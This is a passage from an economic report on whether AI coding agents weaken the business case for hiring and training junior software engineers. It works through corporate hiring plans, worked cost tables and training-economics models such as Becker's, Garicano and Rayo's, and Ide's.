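The junior will also be using the new model. In the third year, the firm is choosing between an agent directed by a busy senior and the same agent directed by someone who has worked in the company's systems for three years. If the second arrangement produces much more, the vendor's progress makes the junior's knowledge more valuable. If the results are the same, the firm has paid for knowledge it does not need. Rivals can buy the tool but not its combination with this knowledge, and the argument for juniors depends on that combination staying valuable.

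### Hiring experienced engineers from outside

A firm that wants experienced engineers can recruit people trained elsewhere, as long as some company is still training them. According to *IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs* (Fore, 2026), LaMoreaux objects that poaching tends to cost more and that outside hires take longer to adapt to a company's systems and culture. Both points are plausible, but LaMoreaux gives no figures for either, and an experienced recruit may overtake a junior within months despite a slow start.

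Some companies have recently had to rehire for skills they had cut. People Matters' *IBM CHRO announces 3x entry-level hiring after $70 billion market value loss* reports that Ford rehired hundreds of engineers to fix quality problems that automation could not resolve. It also cites a survey by the recruiter Robert Half in which 32% of US hiring managers had eliminated roles because of AI and then rehired for the same or similar ones. These cases weaken the claim that AI had replaced those workers. They also show that a firm can reverse the mistake while enough trained people are looking for work, so waiting to hire does less harm.

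### One junior over five years

The numbers below are invented to show how the premises fit together. Each yearly value is what the junior's work is worth to the firm minus salary and colleagues' teaching time, in thousands of dollars. The junior has an 80% chance of staying from each year to the next, as in Beck's example. In the last column, AI has also taken over simple tickets that would have been worth 30 in the first year.

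| Year | Value if the junior stays | Chance of still being there | Expected value | Expected value with AI doing simple tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −70 | 100% | −70.0 | −100.0 |
| 2 | −10 | 80% | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| 3 | +30 | 64% | +19.2 | +19.2 |
| 4 | +50 | 51% | +25.6 | +25.6 |
| 5 | +60 | 41% | +24.6 | +24.6 |
| Total | +60 | | −8.6 | −38.6 |

A junior who is certain to stay earns the firm 60. If the junior has an 80% chance of staying each year, the firm expects to lose about 9, or about 39 if AI also does the simple tickets. The firm bears the costs early, when the junior is sure to be there, but the benefits come later, when there is a good chance the junior has moved to another company.

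The chance of staying decides the matter. Call it *p*. The firm breaks even when

−70 − 10*p* + 30*p*² + 50*p*³ + 60*p*⁴ = 0

which happens at *p* of about 83%. At 70% the expected loss is 31, and at 90% there is a gain of 21. The 30 that AI removes from the first year is a serious loss, but a junior who was certain to stay would still leave the firm 30 ahead. Once AI does the simple tickets, the break-even chance of staying rises to about 92.5%, which few employers could count on.

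The junior's yearly value rises by 60, then 40, 20 and 10. Because these gains shrink, the example does not assume strict compounding, yet the hire can still be profitable. The table also leaves out what the junior teaches others. If an engineer who reaches the fifth year saves the firm 21 by training newcomers, a 41% chance of that saving is worth 8.6, which offsets the expected loss. A saving of that size could be realistic for a firm with many juniors.

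Faster learning makes a junior much more valuable to the firm. Suppose the junior skips the −10 year and reaches third-year value in the second year, making the five yearly values −70, +30, +50, +60 and +60. If the junior has an 80% chance of staying, the firm now expects to gain 41, or 11 if AI does the simple tickets. If Beck is right about the shorter ramp, juniors could be worth hiring even with AI doing much of their early work. If juniors learn more slowly because AI does the work, the loss grows.

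Stopping at five years also biases the result against the junior. A sixth year at +60, which 33% of juniors would reach, adds nearly 20 and turns the loss of 9 into a gain of 11. Accounting for interest would lower the gain, because money that arrives in year six is worth less than the same amount spent in year one.

The forecast about AI affects the total by changing what an engineer is worth in later years. If agents become good enough to halve an engineer's value in years three to five, the firm loses 10 even on a junior who is certain to stay. If agents double that value by letting experienced people apply their judgment to more work, the firm gains 61 even with an 80% chance that the junior stays. A positive total is not enough to justify hiring a junior, because a firm that can recruit experienced people cheaply has to compare the junior with them rather than with an unfilled position.

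### What IBM and Salesforce have done

IBM has made the best-known commitment to hiring juniors. In February, LaMoreaux announced that the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, including for software developers and "all these jobs we're being told AI can do". Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026) quotes LaMoreaux as saying that "AI can do most of" the entry-level jobs of two to three years ago. IBM has therefore rewritten the jobs so that junior engineers spend less time on routine coding and more with customers.

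The stated reason is the supply of future staff. Without entry-level hires, LaMoreaux said, in three to five years "there's no pipeline; the well simply dries up". This reasoning assumes that juniors improve, that hiring from outside is a poor substitute, and that enough juniors will stay.

IBM's record is more mixed than the slogan. In October 2025, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said IBM would probably hire more graduates over the next year than it had in the past few. A week later, the company announced it would cut thousands of jobs. A spokesperson said new hiring would keep its US headcount roughly flat, according to Fore, so IBM was changing who it employed more than how many people it employed. In June, according to Fortune (2026), the company repeated its plan to triple entry-level hiring. It did so again in July, days after weak preliminary results sent its shares down about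 25%. Keeping the plan after that drop suggests it is more than a publicity exercise.

IBM announced a tripling without saying how many people it involves, so outsiders cannot tell whether it means hundreds of juniors or many thousands. IBM also sells AI tools and consulting, so it benefits when customers believe that AI and hiring go together.

Salesforce is reputed to have made the opposite bet. "We're not going to hire any new engineers this year," Benioff said in 2025, crediting AI with a 30% rise in engineering productivity, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says no plans to hire more engineers*. In May 2026, he told investors that the company was still "not hiring more engineers" and that their number had held at around 15,000 for about two years, while the sales team grew.

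Yet in April, Benioff had announced on social media that Salesforce was hiring 1,000 new graduates and interns to "ride the AI exponential", according to *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says AI won’t kill entry-level jobs* (Angelo, 2026). The company had cut fewer than 1,000 jobs in February. On 6 May, Salesforce (2026) confirmed that the recruits would work in engineering, product, sales and other areas, and called them a competitive edge because they already know how to work with AI. It also promised "reverse mentorship", in which graduates offer fresh perspectives in exchange for experienced colleagues' knowledge of the company.

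The two policies can coexist. A company that keeps 15,000 engineers and loses 10% a year, an assumed rate, has to recruit 1,500 a year to stay the same size. It can therefore freeze its total and still hire many engineers, including juniors. Salesforce has not said how many of the 1,000 are engineers or how many are interns who will leave after a summer, so its junior hiring could be rising or falling.

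Other employers' plans are mixed. The file-sharing company Dropbox is expanding its internship and graduate programmes by 25%, and the consultancy McKinsey planned to increase North American hiring by 12% in 2026. In a survey by the advisory firm Teneo, 67% of chief executives said AI was increasing their entry-level headcount, but the recruitment firm Korn Ferry found that 37% of organisations planned to replace early-career roles with AI. US employers surveyed by the National Association of Colleges and Employers expected to hire 5.6% more graduates from the class of 2026. Of these employers, 11.4% expected to hire fewer, and just under 16% of that group (less than 2% of all the employers) gave AI as a reason. These are intentions across many kinds of job, and the surveys asked different people different questions, so they don't show how many junior engineers will get work.

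Salesforce already has results to support its approach, in the productivity figure and the 13-day migration, though both numbers come from the company itself. IBM has so far reported only a plan. Results for juniors take longer. On the figures in the five-year example, the people IBM hired in 2026 would not be worth more than they cost until 2028, and IBM would also need to report how many had stayed before anyone could judge the outcome.

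## Who pays for training, and whether AI breaks the bargain

In the five-year example, the firm paid for a junior's early years and lost money if the junior left too soon. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s. One common answer is that juniors pay for their training by doing useful work for less than it is worth. We call this arrangement the training bargain. The bargain depends on juniors having useful work to do, and coding agents now do much of that work for very little money.

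### General and specific skill

The economist Gary Becker (not the Becker of the METR trial) set out the classic account of who pays for training in *Investment in Human Capital* (1962). The answer depends on where else the skill is useful. General skills are worth as much to other employers as to the firm that paid for the training, while specific skills are worth something only at the firm that taught them.

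Debugging is a general skill, and knowing a firm's own billing system is a specific one. Some skills fall in between, such as knowing the rules that card companies impose on payment systems, which matter to only a few hundred employers. One ticket can also teach both kinds. For example, a junior who fixes a rounding fault can learn about debugging and about the firm's largest customer.

Suppose a firm spends $30,000 of senior engineers' time on training that raises a junior's output by $20,000 a year at any employer. If the firm doesn't raise the junior's salary, a rival can offer almost $20,000 more and still profit. The firm must then match the offer or lose the engineer, and either way it gets no return on its $30,000. In a competitive market, therefore, workers rather than firms pay for general training, because workers receive the whole gain. They usually pay by accepting a lower wage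 while they learn. Becker's *Summary and Conclusions* describes the result as lower earnings at younger ages and higher earnings later. Firms can pay for training in skills that are useful only at their own firm and keep the return, because rivals will not bid for those skills.

The online retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied had this problem, since it lost more of the engineers whose teams had sat together.

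### Why firms pay anyway

Many firms do pay for general training. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999) explain this in *Beyond Becker* by dropping the assumption that employers compete perfectly for workers. A firm can then profit from training that raises an engineer's output by more than it raises the salary the engineer could get elsewhere. If training lifts yearly output from $120,000 to $150,000 and the market salary from $100,000 to $115,000, the firm's yearly margin grows by $15,000, from $20,000 to $35,000. Training that cost $30,000 pays for itself if the engineer stays more than two years. Economists call this pattern wage compression, because pay differs less between skilled and unskilled workers than output does. Acemoglu and Pischke argue in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* that compression in effect turns general skills into firm-specific ones.

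Pay can lag behind output because changing jobs takes time and effort, or because other employers cannot tell how good someone is. Acemoglu and Pischke's *Why Do Firms Train?* models the second reason. The current employer has seen the engineer's work, while a rival has seen only a CV and an interview. The model has two stable outcomes. In one, few people quit, and employers have more power over pay and train a lot. In the other, many people quit and employers train little.

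Bhaskar and Holden's *Wage Differentiation via Subsidised General Training* (2003) shows that firms may also pay for general training to attract better applicants, even in a competitive market, if they cannot adjust each person's pay to their ability. *Is wage compression a necessary condition for firm-financed general training?* (2004) concludes that it is not strictly necessary, though it gives firms more reason to pay.

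Software looks closer to the outcome in which many workers leave and employers train little. Employers can set programming tests and sometimes read an applicant's public code, so a trained engineer can fairly easily prove a skill to a rival employer. AI could change this, because once anyone can hand in good code written by an agent, employers can learn less about an author from finished work, as happened in the experiment in which students built a web game. Employers who have watched an engineer handle a difficult week would then know something that rivals could not easily learn, and might have more reason to train, though nobody has tested this.

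### Paying with routine work

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, describes the traditional bargain in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. A law firm could bill a first-year lawyer's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which covered the salary and repaid the firm for the training before the lawyer was skilled enough to be worth poaching. In Becker's original problem, the firm fears that a rival will hire away a junior it has trained. Garicano's "AI-Becker problem" is that juniors may not create enough value to be worth training. He repeats a report by the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose about a technology company that no longer hires engineers below a mid-level grade, because coding tools can do the lower-level tasks.

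At a hypothetical software firm, a junior engineer's work is worth $10,000 a month, of which $6,000 comes from routine tickets. The firm breaks even because it pays $8,000 in salary and spends $2,000 of senior engineers' time on teaching. If an AI agent can then do the routine tickets for $500, they are worth at most about $500 to any firm, even if the junior still does them all by hand. The junior's work is now worth $4,500 a month but still costs the firm $10,000. To break even again, the firm would have to cut the salary to $2,500, unless the junior spends the freed time on work worth another $5,500.

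Juniors can also compensate an employer for training by working very hard. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019) models an apprentice who has no money and may leave at any time. In the arrangement that is best for the employer, the apprentice works inefficiently long or hard for little or no pay. Some of the apprentice's tasks depend on what they have learned. A beginner can do the others on the first day, and AI agents can take over many of those.

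*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that practice will need dedicated time. Routine work used to cover the cost of practice without anyone budgeting for it. In *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, Gschwendt and Schilter (2026) expect generative AI to change where firms spend their training money, which could affect people starting their careers.

### Garicano and Rayo's model

The most precise account of how this could go wrong comes from Garicano and Luis Rayo of the Kellogg School of Management, who extend the model in their earlier paper, *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2013). In that model, an expert can teach a novice at any speed and at no cost. The novice has no cash and cannot borrow, and nobody can enforce a promise to pay later. The novice can also leave at any time with everything learned so far, and because the knowledge is general, it is worth just as much elsewhere.

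The expert teaches in instalments, and the novice stays to receive the next one. The expert would get nothing by teaching everything on the first day, because the novice would then have no reason to stay, or by teaching nothing at all.

Suppose a fully trained person produces 100 a year, and both sides value a payment next year at 80% of the same payment today. In the simplest arrangement, the expert first teaches the novice enough to produce 80 a year. A year later, the novice has saved 80, which has grown to 100 with interest, and pays all of it for the remaining knowledge. The novice is just willing to pay this because the last lesson adds 20 a year for ever, which is also worth 100 at the same discount rate. Valued at the start of training, the expert's payment is worth 80.

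The expert can earn more by starting the novice lower and teaching more slowly. The table applies the same formula to longer arrangements, in which the novice hands over everything they produce until the training ends.

| Years the novice works for the expert | Novice's output in the first year | Expert's total in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 64 | 128 |
| 3 | 51 | 154 |
| 4 | 41 | 164 |
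| 5 | 33 | 164 |
| 6 | 26 | 157 |

The best starting point is about 37% of full output, between the rows for four and five years. That fraction is 1/*e* (*e* ≈ 2.718) whatever the discount rate, and Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, call it the "1/e rule". The training is wasteful because the expert deliberately draws out a transfer that could happen all at once. More patient people end up with longer training.

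The expert earns more when some of the novice's skill is specific to the firm. In an extension of the 2013 model, part of the novice's output depends on something the expert owns, such as a factory or a trademark. A company's own software is similar. If an engineer who leaves can produce only 70 a year instead of 100, the firm can keep 30 a year after the training ends. With the same discounting as before, the best training period is three years instead of four or five, and the firm's total rises from 164 to 215.

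### Adding AI: the floor and the ceiling

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models AI as a technology that can do everything a novice can do up to some level of knowledge and may also make experts more productive. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes the first effect as a floor and the second as a ceiling. When the floor rises, Rayo says, "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing", but a rising ceiling gives juniors more to learn, and they will give up more to learn it.

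A shortened version of the argument shows where the danger begins. Let *F*, the floor, be the output of a novice who only just does better than AI. Let *C*, the ceiling, be the output of a fully trained person using AI, and let *r* be the discount rate.

1. A junior who leaves while producing *y* a year keeps *y* a year for ever, which is worth *y*/*r*.
2. A junior who stays gets nothing until training ends and *C* a year afterwards. That prospect becomes more valuable at rate *r* as the end approaches.
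3. To teach as much as possible without losing the junior, the firm keeps the two options equal, so the junior's output grows at rate *r* from *F* to *C*. This takes ln(*C*/*F*)/*r* years.
4. The firm receives all the output during that time. Growth at rate *r* exactly cancels discounting at rate *r*, so each year's output is worth *F* in today's money.

The firm therefore earns

profit = *F* × ln(*C*/*F*) / *r*

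This is largest when ln(*C*/*F*) = 1, so the ceiling is *e* times the floor. A footnote in the 2013 paper supports the shortcut. It covers novices who can already produce something without training. If that starting level is above 1/*e* of full output, their output grows from there at rate *r*.

If AI's floor is lower than *C*/*e*, the firm starts the junior at *C*/*e*, as it would without AI. A higher floor forces the firm to start the junior at that floor, leaving it less to sell. In the table, *r* is 1, so one unit of time is the length of the best possible training. With the discounting used earlier, every profit would be about 4.5 times as large.

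| Floor | Ceiling | Ceiling ÷ floor | Length of training | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 or less | 100 | 2.7 or more | 1.00 | 37 |
| 60 | 100 | 1.7 | 0.51 | 31 |
| 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 18 |
| 80 | 200 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 73 |

Garicano and Rayo call *C*/*F* the expertise leverage ratio. When the ratio is above *e*, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below *e*, training gets shorter and may stop being profitable, but it can also be more profitable than before. In the last row the ratio is under 2.7, yet the firm earns twice what it did before AI. With a floor of 80, a ceiling of about 127 would be enough to restore the original profit of 37.

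Garicano and Rayo changed the definition of the ratio between versions of their paper. The first version divides by AI's output when it works alone. The revised version, which the formula above follows, divides by the output of a novice with just enough knowledge to beat AI. If a graduate produces 100, an agent alone produces 35 and the novice who can just beat it produces 40, the ratio is 2.9 on the old definition and 2.5 on the new one. Kellogg Insight still gives the old definition in its advice to companies.

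The formula leaves out the cost of teaching. Garicano (2025) warns in *AI and the Future of Talent* that collapse is more likely where training new people is expensive. If that cost is 25, the firm still gains 6 with a floor of 60, but with a floor of 80 it loses 7 and will not hire.

The formula also counts everything the junior produces as a gain to the firm. But a software company can run as many copies of an agent as it likes, so it may count only what a junior adds beyond the agent. If other employers value people the same way, the algebra applies to output above the floor, and the firm earns (*C* − *F*)/*e* when *r* is 1. That is about 15 with a floor of 60 and 7 with a floor of 80. In that case no ratio is safe, because any rise in the floor reduces the firm's earnings unless the ceiling rises by at least as much.

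No one has measured the ratio for any occupation. Garicano told the research group Epoch AI that the paper is theoretical and that others should try to estimate the ratio. The interviewer objected that an estimate made three years earlier would already be out of date, and Garicano agreed. A software firm estimating its own ratio would need to know what its agents produce without an engineer, which is hard to define when engineers decide what the agents work on.

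### Does the bargain describe software?

The 2013 paper drew its examples from law firms and management consultancies, where juniors spend years on drudgery for the chance of a partnership. Junior engineers differ from those juniors in several ways.

Junior engineers are well paid from the start, while the novice in the model earns nothing until the training ends. The shortcut can include a salary. If the firm has to pay 60 throughout the training, it keeps only the output above 60, which is at most 40, and the rule of *e* applies to that 40. The firm then earns about 15 instead of 37, and only if the junior starts at about 75% of a fully trained engineer's output. Few graduates can do that. A firm that pays such salaries is funding the early training itself and hoping to recover the money later, when the engineer's pay lags behind their output.

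That is closer to Acemoglu and Pischke's account than to an apprenticeship, and it changes what AI puts at risk. Without the simple tickets, the firm spends more up front. Whether a higher ceiling makes up for this depends on who receives the gain. In Garicano and Rayo's model, the firm benefits because a novice with no money works longer to reach the higher ceiling. But if rivals bid up experienced engineers' pay as fast as AI raises their output, the gain goes to the engineers and the firm's margin doesn't change.

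Engineers also change jobs often, whereas in the model firms pace training so that nobody leaves before it ends. In Beck's example, 20% leave every year. The model also predicts that training lasts roughly 1/*r*, which is 20 years at a discount rate of 5% and four years at 25%. Software has no 20-year apprenticeships, so juniors must be very impatient or firms must have little control over how fast they learn.

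Firms probably lack that control. A consultancy can keep its juniors from specialising by rotating them between clients, but a junior engineer can read public documentation, study open-source code and ask an AI model to explain either. AI may therefore weaken the bargain both by doing the work that juniors exchange for training and by teaching them some of what they would have learned from the firm. The firm still controls access to its own systems and to the people who understand them, so firm-specific skill is the more dependable part of the bargain.

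The model also assumes that AI masters tasks in the same order as people. Garicano defends this with the idea of a "supervision threshold", the level at which someone knows enough to correct AI's mistakes. People compete with AI until they reach this threshold, after which they direct it. The order is less regular in software, where a junior engineer with six months at a firm may be above the threshold on the firm's billing system but far below it on everything else.

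The bargain fits some software employers better than others. A consultancy that charges clients for its juniors' hours is in much the same position as a law firm, and will lose revenue as soon as clients refuse to pay for work an agent can do. A company that sells a product doesn't bill for those hours, so it is more likely to notice that each new junior costs more than the last.

### Changing the contract

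A firm could repair the bargain most directly by offering juniors lower starting pay. In the version with a salary, cutting pay from 60 to 40 saves the firm about 13 in today's money but raises its profit by only 7. The gain is smaller than the saving because a worse-paid junior has more reason to leave, so the firm has to start the training at a lower level and gets less work in the meantime. Lower pay also favours juniors whose families can support them, and if only one firm cuts pay, it will lose its best applicants to the others.

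Rayo suggests in Kellogg Insight that trainees could instead agree to work for lower pay for an extended period after their training, while acknowledging the cost to them. But a trained engineer can leave, which is the problem Becker identified. A repayment clause deals with that by requiring anyone who leaves early to repay part of the training cost. In the invented five-year example, someone leaving after two years would owe $80,000, or $110,000 once AI has taken over the simple tickets. Few people in their mid-twenties could pay that. The clause could also trap people in bad jobs, and an employer could demand repayment even if it had taught them very little.

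A rival might pay the debt to hire the engineer. Professional football works roughly this way, since a club that trains a player can collect a transfer fee from the next club. Garicano told Epoch AI that football was the only such case he could think of. Lending for training is difficult because a lender cannot seize a borrower's skill if the borrower stops paying, and governments guarantee many of the loans that do exist. People who instead sell a share of their future earnings have less reason to earn, because they keep less of the money.

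Longer commitments run into the same limits, because an employer cannot force anyone to keep working. California, where many software companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Technology firms more often reward staying, typically with shares that employees receive in stages over several years. This keeps people longer, but it uses up part of the return the firm was trying to protect, and a rival can offer its own shares to replace those an employee gives up by leaving. A fair commitment would also require the firm to promise several years of teaching, when it does not know what AI agents will be able to do a year from now.

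More training before hiring would move the cost to students, their families and taxpayers. Rayo favours this route and thinks universities should teach broad principles that help people direct AI and judge its output. In the model, a graduate who can already beat AI benefits the firm only by saving it the cost of training them to that level. With a floor of 80 and a start-up cost of 25, this saving turns the firm's loss of 7 into a gain of 18. The gain cannot exceed 18 unless the ceiling rises, because the graduate's education does not increase what the firm has left to teach. Universities also have to guess the floor years ahead. Students who began a four-year degree in autumn 2022, for example, started before ChatGPT existed and graduated when coding agents were common.

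Finally, firms could change the work that juniors do in exchange for training. Garicano suggested to Epoch AI that firms might hire fewer juniors and train them by having them review AI's output. Checking is scarce and valuable in a team that uses agents, so a junior who does it well still gives the firm something valuable in return. But the firm pays both the junior and a senior to read the same code until the junior's reviews are good enough that the senior can stop rechecking it. Whether the bargain works depends on how many months the junior needs to reach that point.

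## What happens if most firms stop training juniors

A firm that trains a junior pays for the training, but the engineer may then leave for another firm. In the five-year example with AI doing the simple tickets, the risk of the junior leaving turned a $30,000 gain into an expected loss of about $39,000. The junior's general skill still benefits the next employer, so the industry and its engineers together could gain from hiring that each firm has good reason to avoid.

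If every firm considers only its own costs, each saves money by hiring only seniors, and some years later they all compete for a shrinking number of them. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the payroll study, told IMD, a Swiss business school, that "when the pyramid becomes a diamond, you're in for trouble downstream." The pyramid is a firm with many juniors under a few seniors, and the diamond is one with few juniors and many experienced staff.

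Most firms have not stopped training juniors, if the German managers Rost and Stephany surveyed are typical. There is also little sign yet of a shortage of experienced workers. *The Capability Transfer* cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that in May 2026, people with more than ten years' experience sent 30% of applications for entry-level jobs in the United States, more than any other group. The figures cover all occupations, but they suggest that employers can still find experienced workers.

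### Whether a shortage would correct itself

An externality is a harm or benefit to others that a decision-maker has no reason to consider. The standard example is a factory that pollutes a river used by people downstream. Similarly, a firm that stops training juniors seems to harm everyone who will later need a senior engineer.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a shortage would raise senior pay. This is a pecuniary externality, an effect that works through prices. In a well-functioning market it wastes nothing, because the extra salary employers pay goes to seniors. Higher senior pay also makes junior jobs more valuable, so by Becker's argument juniors should accept lower pay to get them, and training should become profitable again.

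Higher senior pay could easily make it worthwhile for juniors to accept lower salaries during training. Suppose a shortage adds $20,000 a year to senior pay, and a junior expects to receive it for 20 years after five years of training. At an interest rate of 10%, that is worth about $106,000 today, far more than the $39,000 that the firm expects to lose. Giving up $39,000 of salary would therefore be a good investment for a junior, but few people just out of university can afford to do it.

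### Juniors who cannot pay for a good mentor

Ide builds a model of the whole economy around this inability to pay. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Every project consists of *N* routine tasks, of which machines can do *I*, so an expert running a project hires *N* − *I* novices. An expert with skill *q* produces

output = *q* × *m*^*I* × *h*^(*N* − *I*)

where *m* and *h* are the productivity of a machine and a novice on one task, and *m* is larger. A novice who works beside an expert has exactly that expert's skill in the next period.

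Each expert trains more than one novice, so only the best experts, a share of 1/(*N* − *I*), need to be mentors. Their skills spread, so each generation is better than the last, and long-run output grows by a factor of (*N* − *I*)^θ each period. θ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when outstanding experts are more common.

In Ide's illustration, *N* is 2.7, *I* is 1 and θ is 0.5. Each working expert has 1.7 novices, the top 59% of experts are mentors, and output grows by 30% a period. If machines learn to do another half a task, the number of novices per working expert falls to 1.2. The top 83% of experts must then be mentors to give every novice a place, and growth falls to 9.5%. Entry-level employment does not change, but some novices learn from people who would not have been good enough to teach before, and they later become weaker mentors themselves.

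Automation still raises output at first. If Δ is the amount of newly automated work, output after *t* periods, relative to what it would have been without the change, is

(*m*/*h*)^Δ × (1 − Δ/(*N* − *I*))^(−(1 − θ)) × (1 − Δ/(*N* − *I*))^(θ*t*)

The first term is the gain from using better machines. The second comes from experts who could not profitably hire novices before and now can. The third is the loss from slower learning, which grows every period. If machines are twice as productive as novices, output is 68% above its original path at first, 41% above after one period, 19% above after two, and slightly below after three. Ide's discount factor implies periods of about ten years, so the loss would take about three decades to outweigh the gains.

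Novices would take lower pay to work with better experts, but pay cannot fall below zero and they cannot borrow against skills they don't yet have. The best experts therefore have more applicants than places and cannot charge novices what a place is worth. When a machine becomes slightly better than a novice, these experts use the machine instead, although the novice would have gained more from the place than the expert saves. This is an externality, because the expert does not consider the benefit to the novice or to everyone the novice would later teach. Software salaries are far above zero, but firms' unwillingness to pay less than the customary starting salary has the same effect.

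The number of novices per expert can also rise. Suppose an expert runs one project with four novices, and AI halves the number each project needs. If the expert now has time for three projects, six novices learn from the same person. Ide finds that this cannot happen if the times needed to supervise machines and novices simply add up, since every hour spent checking machines is an hour not spent with novices. For the number to rise, machines must be far more productive than novices, and using them must in effect make the whole project quicker to supervise.

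Anthropic's experience looks more like the unfavourable case. Its agents spend much of their time waiting for a person's attention, and juniors make up a smaller share of its engineering hires than before. Its experts therefore seem to be using the time they save to run more agents.

No study has yet followed displaced juniors to see whose teams they join. Ide relies on evidence from other shocks, such as Oyer's research on economists who finished their training when universities were hiring little. They started at lower-ranked institutions, and the effects on their research lasted. That supports the idea that a first job matters, but it doesn't show how AI changes who gets which job. Ide also finds that automating tasks from which novices learn nothing doesn't harm training. Beane's company tries to measure which tasks novices learn from.

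### Juniors who will not wait for the reward

Even if juniors could borrow freely, too few might choose a career that pays well only later. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) compares a "traditional" career, which needs no experience and pays the same throughout, with a "modern" one, which starts with junior tasks and leads to senior tasks that only people with that experience can do. Because automation can do junior tasks, juniors cannot earn more than it costs to automate their work. Seniors become more valuable because more junior work is available for them to build on.

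If α is the weight of senior work in output, senior pay for each unit of skill is

senior pay = α × ((1 − α)/junior pay)^((1 − α)/α)

The table uses the paper's example of α = 2/3, scaled so that junior pay starts at 100. In the last column, money earned late in a career counts for two-thirds as much as the same sum earned early.

| Cost of automating junior work | Junior pay | Senior pay | Total | Value at the start of a career |
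|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high to be worthwhile | 100 | 200 | 300 | 233 |
| 10% below the old junior pay | 90 | 211 | 301 | 231 |
| 70% below the old junior pay | 30 | 365 | 395 | 273 |

In the middle row, automation barely saves money, which economists call "so-so" automation. Senior pay rises, as optimists predict, and lifetime pay is slightly higher. But the modern career is worth less to someone choosing it, because more of the money comes late. Some people switch to traditional work, where they produce less over a lifetime, and long-run output falls. In the bottom row, the savings are large enough to make the modern career more attractive than before.

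Total output rises at first because the economy still has all the seniors who trained before automation. It falls only when a smaller generation replaces them, so the decline is hard to anticipate.

Asriyan and colleagues assume perfect competition and free borrowing, and the resulting path of the economy is efficient, meaning nobody can gain without someone else losing. People who are already senior when automation arrives get the higher senior pay without having taken the lower junior pay. A policy that prevented the fall in output would have to take that gain away or make another group pay. In Ide's model, by contrast, a policy could raise the total income of current and future generations, because experts overlook part of the value of a training place.

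Coding agents seem closer to the bottom row, since even at the company with the doubling target they cost only a small part of an engineer's salary. But the full cost also includes the time seniors spend checking the agents' work, and including it could move some kinds of work back towards the middle row.

To test the mechanism, Asriyan and colleagues used US census data from 1970 to 2020. For each industry, they measured whether the workers whose tasks overlapped most with the text of robot patents were young or old in 1980. Controlling for an industry's total exposure to robots, industries where the exposed workers were one standard deviation younger lost about 10% more employment after 1990, with no such difference before then. Results were similar for software patents. The average age of workers also rose in industries where automation affected younger workers.

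This is reasonable evidence that automating junior work shrinks an industry, but it does not show the paper's main claim, that national output fell. Other changes, such as growing imports from the 1990s onwards, may also have hurt some of the same industries. The effects of robots and older software are a poor guide to the effects of agents that can also do part of a senior's job.

### Hiring freezes and the lost cohort

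Pay could eventually attract enough people, but too late. In *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026) model firms with a fixed amount of work that juniors or seniors can do. Each senior does more of it than a junior. Juniors who get work may become seniors in the next period, and some people in both groups leave.

The table shows one of the paper's examples, with 100 tasks to complete in each period. AI raises a senior's output from 1.4 tasks to 2.42 and a junior's from 1 to 1.02. In each period, 41% of seniors and half of juniors leave, and 79% of juniors learn enough to be promoted if they stay.

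| Period | Seniors | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 41 | 43 |
| 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 2 | 24 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 |
| 4 | 28 | 31 |
| Long run | 29 | 30 |

In a model by Friebel and colleagues, firms stop hiring juniors when AI arrives because the existing seniors can do almost all the work. In the next period, too few people are ready for promotion, and firms rush to hire. One period would last about ten years if 5% of seniors left the profession each year. They call the juniors who arrive in the first period a "lost cohort". The people who come after them benefit from the shortage.

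The swings occur only when AI widens the gap between seniors and juniors enough. In this example, that means a senior does at least about 1.5 times as much as a junior. If AI helps both groups almost equally, the number of juniors dips and recovers smoothly.

In the long run, the ratio of juniors to seniors equals the share of seniors who leave divided by the share of juniors who become seniors, which here is 0.41/(0.79 × 0.5) = 1.04. Productivity does not affect this ratio. If the amount of work is fixed, more productive workers mean fewer jobs at both levels in the same proportion. Faster learning lowers the ratio permanently, so if Beck is right that AI can shorten a junior's training, the industry will need fewer juniors for each senior even if nothing goes wrong.

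Firms in the basic model react more sharply than real ones probably would. Pay moves to its new level as soon as AI arrives and doesn't respond to the shortage that follows. Any firm can also hire seniors from outside when it needs them, so none has a reason to keep extra juniors through the freeze. In a version where juniors and seniors do different work, pay does respond. Junior jobs are then scarce for one generation and plentiful for the next, and those who start when jobs are scarce go on to earn more. In another version, seniors promoted from within know things that outsiders don't, so a freeze lowers the firm's value, which gives managers a private reason to avoid one.

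### Learning that no firm or junior can buy alone

A junior with savings could still get too little practice if the amount available depends on what the whole industry does. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, assume that workers' skill grows at a rate proportional to the range of tasks that people still do. Workers who gain enough skill become managers, who stop learning and create new tasks. Cheaper AI takes over existing tasks but also helps managers create new ones.

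Suppose an industry has 100 kinds of task. If agents take 60, juniors learn at 40% of the old speed. If seniors with agents also open up 60 new kinds of work that people do first, juniors return to the old speed. A single firm has almost no influence on this speed and ignores it. A junior who offers to work for less cannot change it either, because one wage is too small to alter a firm's decision to automate.

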